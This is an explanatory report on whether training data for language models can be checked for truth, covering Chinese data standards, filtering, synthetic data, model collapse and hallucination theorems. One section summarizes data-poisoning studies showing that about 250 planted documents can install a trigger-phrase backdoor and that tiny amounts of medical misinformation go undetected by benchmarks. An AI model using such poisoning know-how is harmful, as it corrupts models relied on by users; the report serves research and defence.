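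*TBDFiltering* (2026) took its scoring instructions from FineWeb-Edu, a widely used web collection filtered for educational value. Models trained on 172 billion tokens of the filtered text did significantly better across eight common tasks than models trained on randomly chosen text. Educational pages are probably more accurate than average, so this kind of filter may well raise the share of true statements. But a page's high score is weak evidence that any particular statement on it is true, because a confident, well-organised lesson can contain errors.

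Yandex's method comes closest to selecting for truth. Its engineers selected pages rich in facts and judged the selection partly by whether training on it improved answers to factual questions. Pages full of false answers would have lowered the score. However, this works only for facts resembling those in the test. The answer key could also repeat an encyclopedia's errors, because annotators checked the answers to encyclopedia-based questions against the source article.

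Yandex also measured how much useful material its filters had removed. Its engineers found web pages that helped to answer their test questions, then looked for those pages in the training collection. Only 35% were there. Yandex had never collected another 41%, and its filters had discarded the remaining 24%, or about two in five of the useful pages that reached them. A truth filter would discard even more useful pages if it rejected every page it could not confirm.

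### China's sampling tests

China has turned its rules on training data into numerical tests. The first version was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote to support the Interim Measures. Providers were to do the assessment it set out, themselves or through an outside agency, and submit the results when they registered a service.

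Two national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) kept the main figures, and *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) added more detailed rules for the data.

| Check | Pass mark | What counts against the data |
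|---|---|---|
| Each source, sampled before and after collection | No more than 5% bad content | 29 listed risks, mostly legal and political |
| At least 4,000 randomly chosen items, checked by people | At least 96% free of bad content | The listed safety risks |
| At least 10% of all the data, checked by software | At least 98% free of bad content | The listed safety risks |
| "Truthfulness assessment" of the data | None | Not defined |

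A source can be a website, a supplier or an entire public dataset. The provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". Even when a source is within the limit, the provider must filter all the data before training. The 2025 version of the basic requirements applies the 4,000-item check separately to each type of data, such as text and images.

These percentages mostly measure how much content is unlawful or politically unacceptable. The 29 risks include inciting subversion, promoting violence, several kinds of discrimination, infringing intellectual property and violating privacy. One is "false and harmful information", the narrower wording used in the Interim Measures, so a harmless page that gives the wrong height for a mountain would pass.

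Inaccuracy falls under a separate category, which applies to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical and financial information. It covers content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception." Content in this category does not count toward the 5% limit. But TC260 included the category among the 31 risks that counted in the 4,000-item check, so a grossly wrong medical page could have counted against a medical service, though the check was still far from a general test of truth.

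True content can also fail, because the listed risks include harming the national image and disclosing trade secrets, and an accurate page can do either. A developer could therefore improve its pass rate by deleting true statements.

The sample itself is a reasonable size for estimating a percentage. If 160 of 4,000 items are bad, the failure rate is exactly 4% and the data passes. The usual 95% margin of error is

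1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percentage points either way. The true rate is therefore probably between 3.4% and 4.6%. A collection in which 5% of the items were bad would pass only about one time in 500.

However, 4% of a large collection is a lot of text. In a collection of a billion documents, a sample that just passes is consistent with 34 to 46 million bad ones. Even if the checkers found no bad documents in their sample of 4,000, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the collection contained fewer than about 750,000. The software checks 100 million of the billion documents, so chance hardly affects its result, but its mistakes do. If it recognised only half of the bad documents, a measured rate of 2% would mean a true rate of about 4%.

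The data specification has a separate clause on truth, in which the State Administration for Market Regulation requires providers to carry out a 真实性评估, an assessment of the data's truthfulness. DigiChina translated the same word, 真实性, as "veracity" in the April 2023 draft, though it can also mean authenticity. The general requirements in an earlier draft of the specification, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), did not include such an assessment.

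The final specification gives no method, sample size or pass mark for this assessment. An evaluator checks design documents, logs and equipment to confirm that the provider did it. The requirement is a light duty of effort, because a provider fails the evaluation for skipping the assessment but not for finding a high rate of false statements.

### How much damage a few false documents can do

Experiments with planted documents suggest that a model's errors don't simply rise in proportion to the errors in its training data, so a low percentage of false text may not be reassuring.

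Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%. The supplement to their paper, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, describes training runs of about 31 billion and 105 billion tokens, so 0.001% of the larger run would be about a million tokens.

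The increase was modest, but the corrupted models performed as well as the clean ones on standard benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which *FinerWeb-10BT* used to judge its quality filter. A developer that relied on such scores could conclude that its data was good even though it contained dangerous medical advice.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether planted documents have less effect when a model is trained on more data. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In each model's training data, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

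The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were no better protected than the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern when they planted examples during fine-tuning and when they tried to make a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching effect.

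Rules based on percentages are poorly suited to detecting a small number of planted documents. If a billion documents include 250 planted ones, a random sample of 4,000 has only about a one in 1,000 chance of containing any of them. A 10% sample would contain about 25, too few among 100 million documents to visibly affect a pass rate. China's data specification recommends screening for planted data, but this screening is optional in its evaluation.

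However, getting a model to produce gibberish is very different from getting it to state a falsehood. The phrase that set off the gibberish presumably appeared nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicted the planted documents. A false date for a well-known law would be contradicted by every page that gives the right one. Souly and colleagues also tested training sets of at most 260 billion tokens, and the largest current ones are many times bigger.

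Experiments on false facts show weaker effects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, rising to 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. This training came after the model's original training, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the same number of documents would have in a full pretraining collection.

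*Rewriting History* (2025) changed pretraining data by adding or removing documents relevant to particular facts. Adding documents generally made a model more likely to learn a fact, and removing them made it less likely. But some models failed to learn facts despite the added documents, and others learned facts despite the removals. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will repeat a false sentence in its training data, or that removing the sentence will stop the model from making the same claim.

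Asking the model directly may also fail to reveal false training data. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false facts and then had them play Guess the Capital, a game in which they chose cards based on their factual knowledge. Even when a model answered a direct question about a fact correctly, the false training still pushed its choices in the game towards the planted answer.

Given these results, an isolated false sentence on a popular subject is a minor concern. A cluster of false documents on a subject that few other pages cover is more dangerous, because little in the collection contradicts them. Developers with a limited budget for checking would do better to spend it on rarely covered subjects than to spread it evenly across the web.

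### Where checking works

The reply to the case against feasibility is that a developer need not treat all its data alike. On the earlier assumptions, an encyclopedia of five billion words, roughly the size of the English Wikipedia, contains 250 million claims, and checking each for a minute would take about 2,100 person-years. That would be expensive but not unreasonable for a government or a very large company. A legal reference work of ten million words would take about four person-years.

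Many such works already have editors, so a developer can rely partly on others' checks. Alber and colleagues separated the parts of The Pile that had serious moderation or other protection against tampering from those open to almost anyone. Collections of medical research were among the protected parts of the 22, while web crawls and discussion sites were among the open ones. Most mentions of medical concepts came from the moderated medical collections, but the web crawl still contributed a significant share.

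Data protected from tampering can still be false. The parts the researchers considered stable included the internal emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and books published before 1919, which they acknowledged might contain outdated medical information. They also considered Wikipedia stable, but warned that vandalism of less popular articles might go unnoticed.

Under the 2025 basic requirements, providers may not use commercial data unless the supplier can make commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting evidence. A publisher licensing a medical handbook might accept such terms, but nobody can make those commitments for the whole web. A commitment gives the developer someone to hold responsible for errors and gives the publisher a reason to look for them, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is true.

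Provenance records help developers remove unreliable data after someone finds an error, but they can't show whether a page is accurate. The State Administration for Market Regulation requires providers to record the web address of data they collect from websites and attach it to each sample. If a website turns out to be publishing invented medical trials, the developer can find everything it took from that site and leave it out of the next training run.

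Checking is also easier within a narrow subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) set out to remove text related to biological weapons from a pretraining collection. It first searched the documents for a list of terms, and about 92% contained too few of them to need further review. The rest went to a classifier that needed more computation and had been trained on examples labelled by experts. A developer could use the same approach to send medical pages to a medical fact-checker.

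Even a narrow subject can include far too many claims for people to check, though. If 8% of the 660 billion claims needed review, that would be about 53 billion. Software would have to check most of them, and it would need a good reference to check them against. The medical checker described above used a database of 416,302 relationships among 21,706 concepts. Another well-known medical database the researchers tried contained only about 11% of the true relationships in their test. A checker that relied on it would have flagged most correct statements as suspect.

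Fine-tuning data is the most practical to check because it is much smaller than pre-training data. China's standards are stricter here. The State Administration for Market Regulation tells providers to check fine-tuning data for mistaken knowledge and, in specialised fields, to identify and deal with wrong, misleading and fabricated statements. The evaluator samples the collection records to confirm that they include the findings of these checks. Under the basic requirements, people must also sample every batch of labelled data that teaches a model to perform tasks, and the provider must have a batch relabelled if they find inaccurate content.

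Researchers are developing methods for this stage. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) starts with documents about particular people or topics, some written by people and others by a model. It removes the claims that a filter marks as incorrect, combines the rest into a training set, and measures how often a model trained on that set hallucinates. According to its subtitle, a model's own internal beliefs can be a useful filter.

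Finally, measuring how much of a collection is true takes far less work than ensuring that all of it is true. A regulator could keep China's sample of 4,000 items and ask whether each is true instead of whether it is lawful. If a researcher spent half an hour on each of 4,000 randomly chosen claims, the work would take 2,000 hours, or one person-year. With a separate category for claims with no settled answer, the sample would give the share of false claims to within a percentage point or so. A rule could require developers to publish that figure for each major source and show that they had acted on the worst sources.

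## Synthetic data and the demand for diversity

A developer that cannot check the open web can instead have a model write new training text, then discard whatever fails a check. This works well in subjects such as programming, where software can tell right answers from wrong ones, and much less well elsewhere. It can also reduce diversity, the fourth property in China's Article 7, because models tend to write what is typical.

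### How developers make synthetic data

Developers usually make synthetic pretraining data by having a model rewrite existing web pages. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), this covers a wider range of subjects than asking a large model to write from its own knowledge, and it costs less because a small model can do the rewriting.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated more than a trillion tokens to compare ways of rewriting web pages. They had a model turn each page into, for example, a list of frequently asked questions, a table, a tutorial or a mathematical word problem with its solution. They then trained small models on equal parts rewritten and original text. Models trained with the word problems averaged 15.3 out of 100 on 12 tests, against 13.8 for models trained on the best ordinary web collection. A generator with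 one billion parameters produced slightly better training text than one with 27 billion.

A higher average test score doesn't show that the rewritten pages are accurate. A small generator probably introduces errors into more pages than a large one does, but few test questions depend on any single page.

Developers also produce synthetic data in other ways, and errors enter differently in each.

| Method | Where the content comes from | How a false statement gets in |
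|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a page | The page | The page is wrong, or the generator misreads it |
| Question-and-answer pairs | Usually a page | The answer goes beyond what the page supports |
| Solved problems | The generator's own reasoning | One step or the final result is wrong |
| Answers from a stronger model | That model's parameters | The weaker model learns the stronger one's mistakes as facts |

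Rewriting can also multiply an error. Suppose a page gives the wrong date for a law and a generator writes ten versions of the page. Software that removes duplicates may keep all ten because the wording differs, and the model then trains on what look like ten separate sources. This repetition could matter because, in the earlier experiment with 40 false facts, the model treated more of them as true when each was asserted in more documents.

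Rephrasing can also remove details. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) had a model rephrase web documents as Wikipedia-style articles. The articles averaged 708 tokens, while the web documents averaged 1,243. Some of the missing text was presumably clutter, but a generator that shortens pages that much will also drop some facts.

### Code and biography

Suppose a developer wants training examples of a program that identifies leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. A generative model writes many candidate programs, and the developer runs each one and keeps those that give the right answers.

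A common incorrect leap-year program checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. It fails for three years in every 400, including 1900 and 2100. If the developer tested ten years chosen at random from a 400-year period, this program would pass about 93% of the time. But the calendar's rule repeats every 400 years, so testing 400 consecutive years covers every case, and a computer can do that in a fraction of a second.

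Most programs have too many distinct cases to test them all, so passing a set of tests usually shows only that a program works on the inputs tested. Proof-checking software gives a stronger guarantee, because it accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows, and the proof covers all cases. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Neither method checks the prose around the answer. A correct leap-year program could pass every test even if a comment in it wrongly credited Julius Caesar with the 400-year rule, which Pope Gregory XIII introduced in 1582.

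Suppose a web page says of a schoolteacher, "She moved to Leeds in 1931 and taught there until she retired." From this, a generator writes the question "When did she start teaching in Leeds?" and the answer "1931". The page doesn't support that answer, since she may have found a post only later. A careful checker could reject the pair by comparing it with the page. But if the page is wrong and she moved in 1933, the question "When did she move to Leeds?" with the answer "1931" would pass the same check. Verifying the date of her move might require the records of a school that has since closed.

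Medical advice has a similar problem. The right dose can depend on the patient, guidelines change, and the evidence comes from trials that take years. In history, a program can compare a date with a reference work, but it can't test what caused a war.

The value of a checker depends on how differently it treats right and wrong answers. If a share *a* of the generated answers is right, and the checker accepts a share *t* of the right answers and *f* of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

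*at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator is right 80% of the time in both programming and biography. A good set of software tests might accept 99% of correct programs and 2% of incorrect ones, which would make the accepted set 99.5% correct. If a biography checker accepted 90% of true answers and 60% of false ones, the accepted set would be only about 86% correct.

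*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a verified subset of synthetic data performed much better than models trained on the unverified data, and in some settings better than models trained on the full human-written dataset. A developer could therefore plausibly vouch for a synthetic collection of programs and proofs, but for biographies it could vouch only that the text agrees with its sources.

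### Model collapse

A separate worry is that models will get steadily worse as they train on one another's output. The best-known evidence is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens, the model then predicted the next 64, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

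They measured perplexity on real text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, where the penalty is the −ln *p* from the first section. A perplexity of 34 means that a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations, which trained without real text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

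Rare material disappears first, for a simple reason. If a fact appears in a share *q* of passages and the next generation trains on *M* sampled passages, the chance that the fact is missing is

(1 − *q*)^*M*.

A fact that appears once in 10,000 passages will be missing from a sample of 10,000 about 37% of the time. Once it is gone, later generations can't recover it without new data. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if this sampling continues indefinitely, only one version survives, and that each version's chance of surviving equals its original share. In the earlier invented example, where nine passages in ten gave the right date for the Interim Measures, every passage would eventually give the same date, with a 10% chance that it was wrong. A dialect that made up 1% of the text would have a 99% chance of vanishing.

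Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues published the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, in April 2024. They could reply before *Nature* published the article because an earlier version of it had been circulating since 2023. They objected that developers don't throw away their old data every time they train a model. They trained successive small language models on children's stories. The error grew when they replaced the previous data with each generation's output, but it stayed level or fell when they added the output to the existing stories.

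They also worked out why in a simple linear model. If synthetic data replaces the old data, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* rounds is *n* times the first round's. If the data accumulates, the newest batch makes up only 1/*i* of the collection at round *i*, and the error it adds shrinks with the square of that share. The total then stays below

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

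times the first round's error. After ten rounds, replacement gives ten times the original error and accumulation about 1.5 times.

The reply is convincing about catastrophic failure but less reassuring about the loss of rare material. In a test on pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the damage without stopping it, and later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. The original children's stories in the language experiment were themselves generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that later models stayed close to their starting data but not that this data was true. A developer that keeps its original web text also retains the errors in that text.

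*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) contradicted the optimistic view by showing mathematically that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. However, its comparison fixes the total amount of data, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer that has already used all the good human text it can find is instead choosing between that text alone and the same text with synthetic data added.

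Part of the disagreement is over the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. One counts any increase in error as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and another cited it as evidence against collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers can readily avoid several of the most alarming scenarios but that the loss of rare data is a real threat.

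Later experiments had mixed results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models. With large amounts of data, a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone brought no such gain but caused no visible degradation, whereas mixtures that included textbooks written entirely by a model showed the patterns that collapse theory predicts. These results cover a single round of training on synthetic data.

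Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated rounds of retraining in which an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, filters each batch of synthetic data. They started an image model on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. Its digits became clearer with the verifier and degraded badly without it.

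The improvement has a limit, because the model eventually matches the verifier, including its errors. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 7. The verifier accepts outputs near 11, so each round moves the model upwards. The model improves until it reaches 10, then gets worse as it approaches 11. In the linear case that Yi and colleagues analysed, a stricter verifier changes how fast the model approaches the verifier's estimate but not where it ends up. If the verifier is a language model with an error about a historical figure, repeated filtering would pass the same error to every model that relies on it.

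### Measuring diversity

The April draft required diverse training data without defining diversity. The word can refer to languages and dialects, sources, topics or viewpoints, and a collection can be much more diverse in some of these respects than in others.

Counting languages is easy but misleading, since a collection may contain only a few pages in some of them. A better measure takes account of their shares. If language *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the text, the effective number of languages is

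*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

If six languages have equal shares of the text, *D* is 6. If one language has 90% and the other five have 2% each, *D* is only about 1.6. The calculation relies on software that recognises languages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes this software as unreliable for languages with little written material online, and dialects are even harder to count.

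The same formula works for sources, using each website's or publisher's share. But a hundred local news sites may print the same agency report, and many pages may be rewritten versions of one original, so a developer should group text by where the information came from before calculating shares.

A classifier can sort documents by topic, but a checklist is better at revealing gaps. For example, a developer could take a list of rare diseases and count how many have at least five independent pages in the collection.

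Diversity of viewpoint is the hardest kind to assess. A researcher could choose 50 contested questions, have readers record the position each sampled document takes, and publish the shares. The result would depend on which questions the researcher chose and which positions the readers recognised. It also wouldn't show what the shares should be. An even split isn't always right, since giving half the documents to the view that the Earth is flat would add diversity but make the data less accurate.

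A simpler approach is to look at who wrote the text. *AboutMe* (2024) took websites whose creators describe themselves and ran ten common data filters on them to see whose pages were kept. Retention rates are a practical measure of how filtering affects diversity. If a filter keeps 60% of all pages but 30% of those in a particular dialect, it has halved that dialect's share.

### Whether accuracy and diversity conflict

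People often argue that a developer can't raise both properties at once, because a strict list of trusted sources leaves out dialects, minority subjects and rare facts. Several studies have found such losses. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a filter modelled on GPT-3's to articles from US high school newspapers and matched the schools to demographic data. *Reflections and New Directions* summarises the study as showing that such filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

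Other papers support this. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which tested 16 automated filters on African American Language, notes that the banned-word list used to create C4, a well-known web dataset, removes a disproportionate amount of text in that dialect. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) concludes that quality and toxicity filters tend to make models serve under-represented communities less well.

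These studies show that filters reduce diversity. But *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, points out that the quality such filters measure does not correspond to truthfulness. A developer that uses them may therefore lose diversity and gain little accuracy.

A filter that really tests for truth could still reduce diversity, because facts that many people have written about are easier to confirm. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 synthetic passages cover well-documented subjects and 100 cover obscure ones, and that 5% of the first group and 10% of the second are false. Suppose also that a filter, which keeps only passages it can confirm elsewhere, keeps 90% of the true passages and 5% of the false ones in the first group, but 30% of the true passages and 3% of the false ones in the second. The share of false passages falls from 5.5% to about 0.3%, but only 27 of the 100 obscure passages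 remain, and 63 of the 73 deleted ones were true.

The damage comes from treating unconfirmed passages as false. The developer could instead keep unconfirmed passages from sources with a good record, or pay someone who knows the subject to check them. One hundred passages are cheap to check by hand, but the obscure part of a real web collection is enormous.

There is also evidence that developers can do without the harshest filters. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) called the benefit of quality filtering an open question and listed three large collections made without it. The makers of one put more computing power into removing duplicates instead. The case for filtering looks stronger in tests by Niklaus and colleagues, where models trained on web pages with high educational scores averaged 11.8, compared with 8.8 for models trained on low-scoring pages. But they also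 found that when they rewrote pages and mixed the new text with good original text, the quality of the source pages made little difference. A developer could therefore rewrite poor pages instead of deleting them. This would preserve their subject matter but not their dialect, since a rewriting model usually produces standard English.

Unfiltered web text is not representative either. *Reflections and New Directions* notes that a small minority of active users writes most web content, and that these users disproportionately come from rich, educated, Western societies. The most direct way to increase diversity is to add material, such as digitised regional newspapers or reference works in smaller languages. If competently edited, this material can also improve accuracy, because independent accounts of the same event expose one another's mistakes. Accuracy and diversity therefore conflict mostly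 because finding good text on neglected subjects costs more than deleting doubtful text.

### What Chinese standards require about sources

China's standards measure diversity mainly by counting sources. Under the 2025 basic requirements, the State Administration for Market Regulation tells providers to increase the diversity of their sources and to have several for each language and each type of data, such as text or images. If they need foreign data, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

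An evaluator checks that the provider's internal rules call for diverse sources, counts the sources for each language, and looks at the balance of foreign and domestic data. The standard sets no ratio. A collection that took 99.9% of its Chinese text from one website and the rest from another would have two sources, though by the formula above its effective number of sources would be about 1.01. Since an open-source dataset counts as a source, a web collection and a rewritten version of it could also count as two sources.

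"Foreign" refers to where the data comes from, regardless of its language. The Chinese term, 境外, covers everything outside mainland China, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so a Chinese-language newspaper from Taipei is foreign.

The requirement to mix domestic and foreign sources has weakened. Under TC260's October 2023 draft, all providers had to use a reasonable mix, which CSET's translators interpreted as a requirement for more foreign-language content. By the May 2024 draft of the national standard, the clause applied only "if it is necessary" to use foreign data. Under the final evaluation method, a provider can pass without using any.

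These clauses don't measure diversity of viewpoint, and other parts of the standard work against it. Providers must remove content that harms the national image and take technical measures to make their services' answers conform more closely to "mainstream perception". CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) says it is unclear how far companies will follow the standards as they rush to develop new models.

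The rules for synthetic data mostly cover record-keeping and safety. An April 2024 draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation would have required providers to record when they obtained any model-generated fine-tuning data and which version of the model generated it, and to filter out content with the listed safety risks. Like the web addresses recorded for collected pages, these records would help a developer remove text from a faulty source.

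A newer regulation, which took effect on 15 July 2026, goes a little further, but only for AI companions and similar services that offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 11 requires providers to make their training data more diverse and to assess the safety and reliability of any synthetic data they use. The regulation excludes services that answer factual questions, where false synthetic data would probably harm accuracy more.

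## Whether false outputs can be ruled out in principle

A model can make false statements even when all its training data is true, as the earlier example of confused dates showed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions discussed below, pretraining makes some of these errors unavoidable. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The result matters for rules on training data, which rest partly on the hope that true data will produce true answers.

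The argument is that producing true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true. A model that produces true statements well can also be used to judge statements, by accepting those to which it gives a high probability and rejecting the rest. If nothing in the data separates true birthdays from false ones, some of these judgments will be wrong, so the model will also produce false birthdays.

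To make this precise, take a finite set of plausible statements and split it into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of statements in each. The training text contains only valid statements. Now build a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then

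err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and *m* is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their frequency in the source text.

Suppose one person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model has to name a date. One date is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so *m* is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and random guessing is indeed wrong 364 times in 365.

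The factor of two arises for each of the judge's two kinds of mistake. An error that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. For true statements that the judge rejects, the factor depends on the model being calibrated. If 30% of the source text consists of true statements to which the model gives a probability below the threshold, they make up 15% of the test. A calibrated model also puts 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Little of that can go to true statements, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each gets no more than 1/|*E*|, so nearly all of the 30% goes to errors.

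None of this depends on the design of the network or on generating text one token at a time. False statements in the training data would cause further errors.

### Birthdays and other one-off facts

The bound is most useful for arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already linked errors on such facts to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. The 2025 paper extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In its example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

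The reason is a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a model's training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, in which 200 people appear once each and 80 people appear ten times each. A statement picked at random has a 20% chance of being the only one about that person. The next statement drawn from the same source therefore has roughly a 20% chance of being about somebody who isn't in the training data, and the model can only guess that person's birthday.

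The 20% is a share of statements, whereas 71% of the people in this example (200 of 280) appear only once. The bound applies to questions that follow the same pattern as the training text, so users who asked mainly about celebrities would see fewer errors, and users researching their ancestors would see more.

The full bound has correction terms. If *s* is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

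err ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

For birthdays, *w* is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. With a million examples, the third term is about 12 points, which leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of only 8%. With 100 million examples, the minimum rises to 18%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model achieves an error rate of about *s*, so for large collections the minimum cannot be much higher than *s*.

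A developer can't get around the theorem by copying each page ten times. No fact would then appear only once, but the theorem assumes independent examples, and the copies add no information about people missing from the data. A filter that kept only claims it could confirm elsewhere wouldn't help either, because it would remove the facts that appear only once, and users would still ask about them.

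The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption. The date on which a law takes effect is easier to guess, because the surrounding text often narrows it to a few weeks. The bound gives no reason to expect errors on facts that every collection repeats, such as the capitals of countries, and Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get these wrong. They also report that a follow-up experiment by other researchers largely corroborated the link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

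Errors also have sources other than one-off facts. Books and articles usually get several mentions, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references to them, yet invented references became one of the best-known faults of chatbots. The *Nature* version suggests that this happens because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Spelling errors have a similar explanation. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few tokens instead of as letters, which makes the letters harder to count. A later model from the same company, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

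### What happens without calibration

Calibration is the assumption that matters most, and pretraining tends to produce it. Suppose that the statements a model rates above the threshold make up 70% of the source text, but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Scaling those probabilities up would lower the average penalty that pretraining minimises, so pretraining pushes the two figures closer. Post-training optimises for other things and can move them apart. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

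Losing calibration can be an improvement. For example, a model that gives the right date for everyone it has seen and says "I don't know" for everyone else makes no errors. But if the source text always gives a date, and 20% of questions concern unseen people, the model puts 20 percentage points more probability on "I don't know" than the text does. δ is then 0.2, which cancels the 20% from one-off facts and lowers the floor on the error rate to zero.

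Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate, and limit the claim to base models, which have only been pretrained. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and does calculations such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates.

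Commercial chatbots have been through post-training, so the birthday bound does not set a minimum error rate for them, but they still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each invented a different meaning instead of declining to answer. The researchers attribute such guessing mainly to tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

*Innovation* (2026) shows that any model that goes beyond the statements it has observed makes errors in proportion to how often it does so, if true statements are rare among the plausible ones it has not seen and none of those is much likelier than the others to be true. Kalai and Vempala's earlier lower bound on errors needed a further assumption about probabilities. Without it, the bound no longer implied any errors once the training collection was large enough, which might suggest that enough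 data would remove them all. The newer bound holds however large the collection is, and a model can avoid it only by never going beyond the statements it has observed.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a more abstract game. An opponent chooses a "language", meaning a set of valid strings, from a known collection and reveals its members one by one, and an algorithm must produce new members. Earlier work required the algorithm to stop making mistakes eventually. The 2026 paper lets mistakes continue forever but limits their rate. It finds a strict hierarchy, in which an algorithm can succeed on some collections at a higher error rate but not at a lower one. The strings are not factual claims, so the result can't be used to set a legal error limit. But it supports the general point that a limit of zero can exclude tasks that a small positive limit would allow.

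Limited memory also causes errors. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies a system that has perfect data and the best possible training but can't store everything. The paper compares this system to a Bloom filter, a compact record of a list that never rejects an item on the list but accepts some items that aren't on it. It proves that the most efficient use of limited memory is to be confident about some false claims, rather than to forget facts or abstain.

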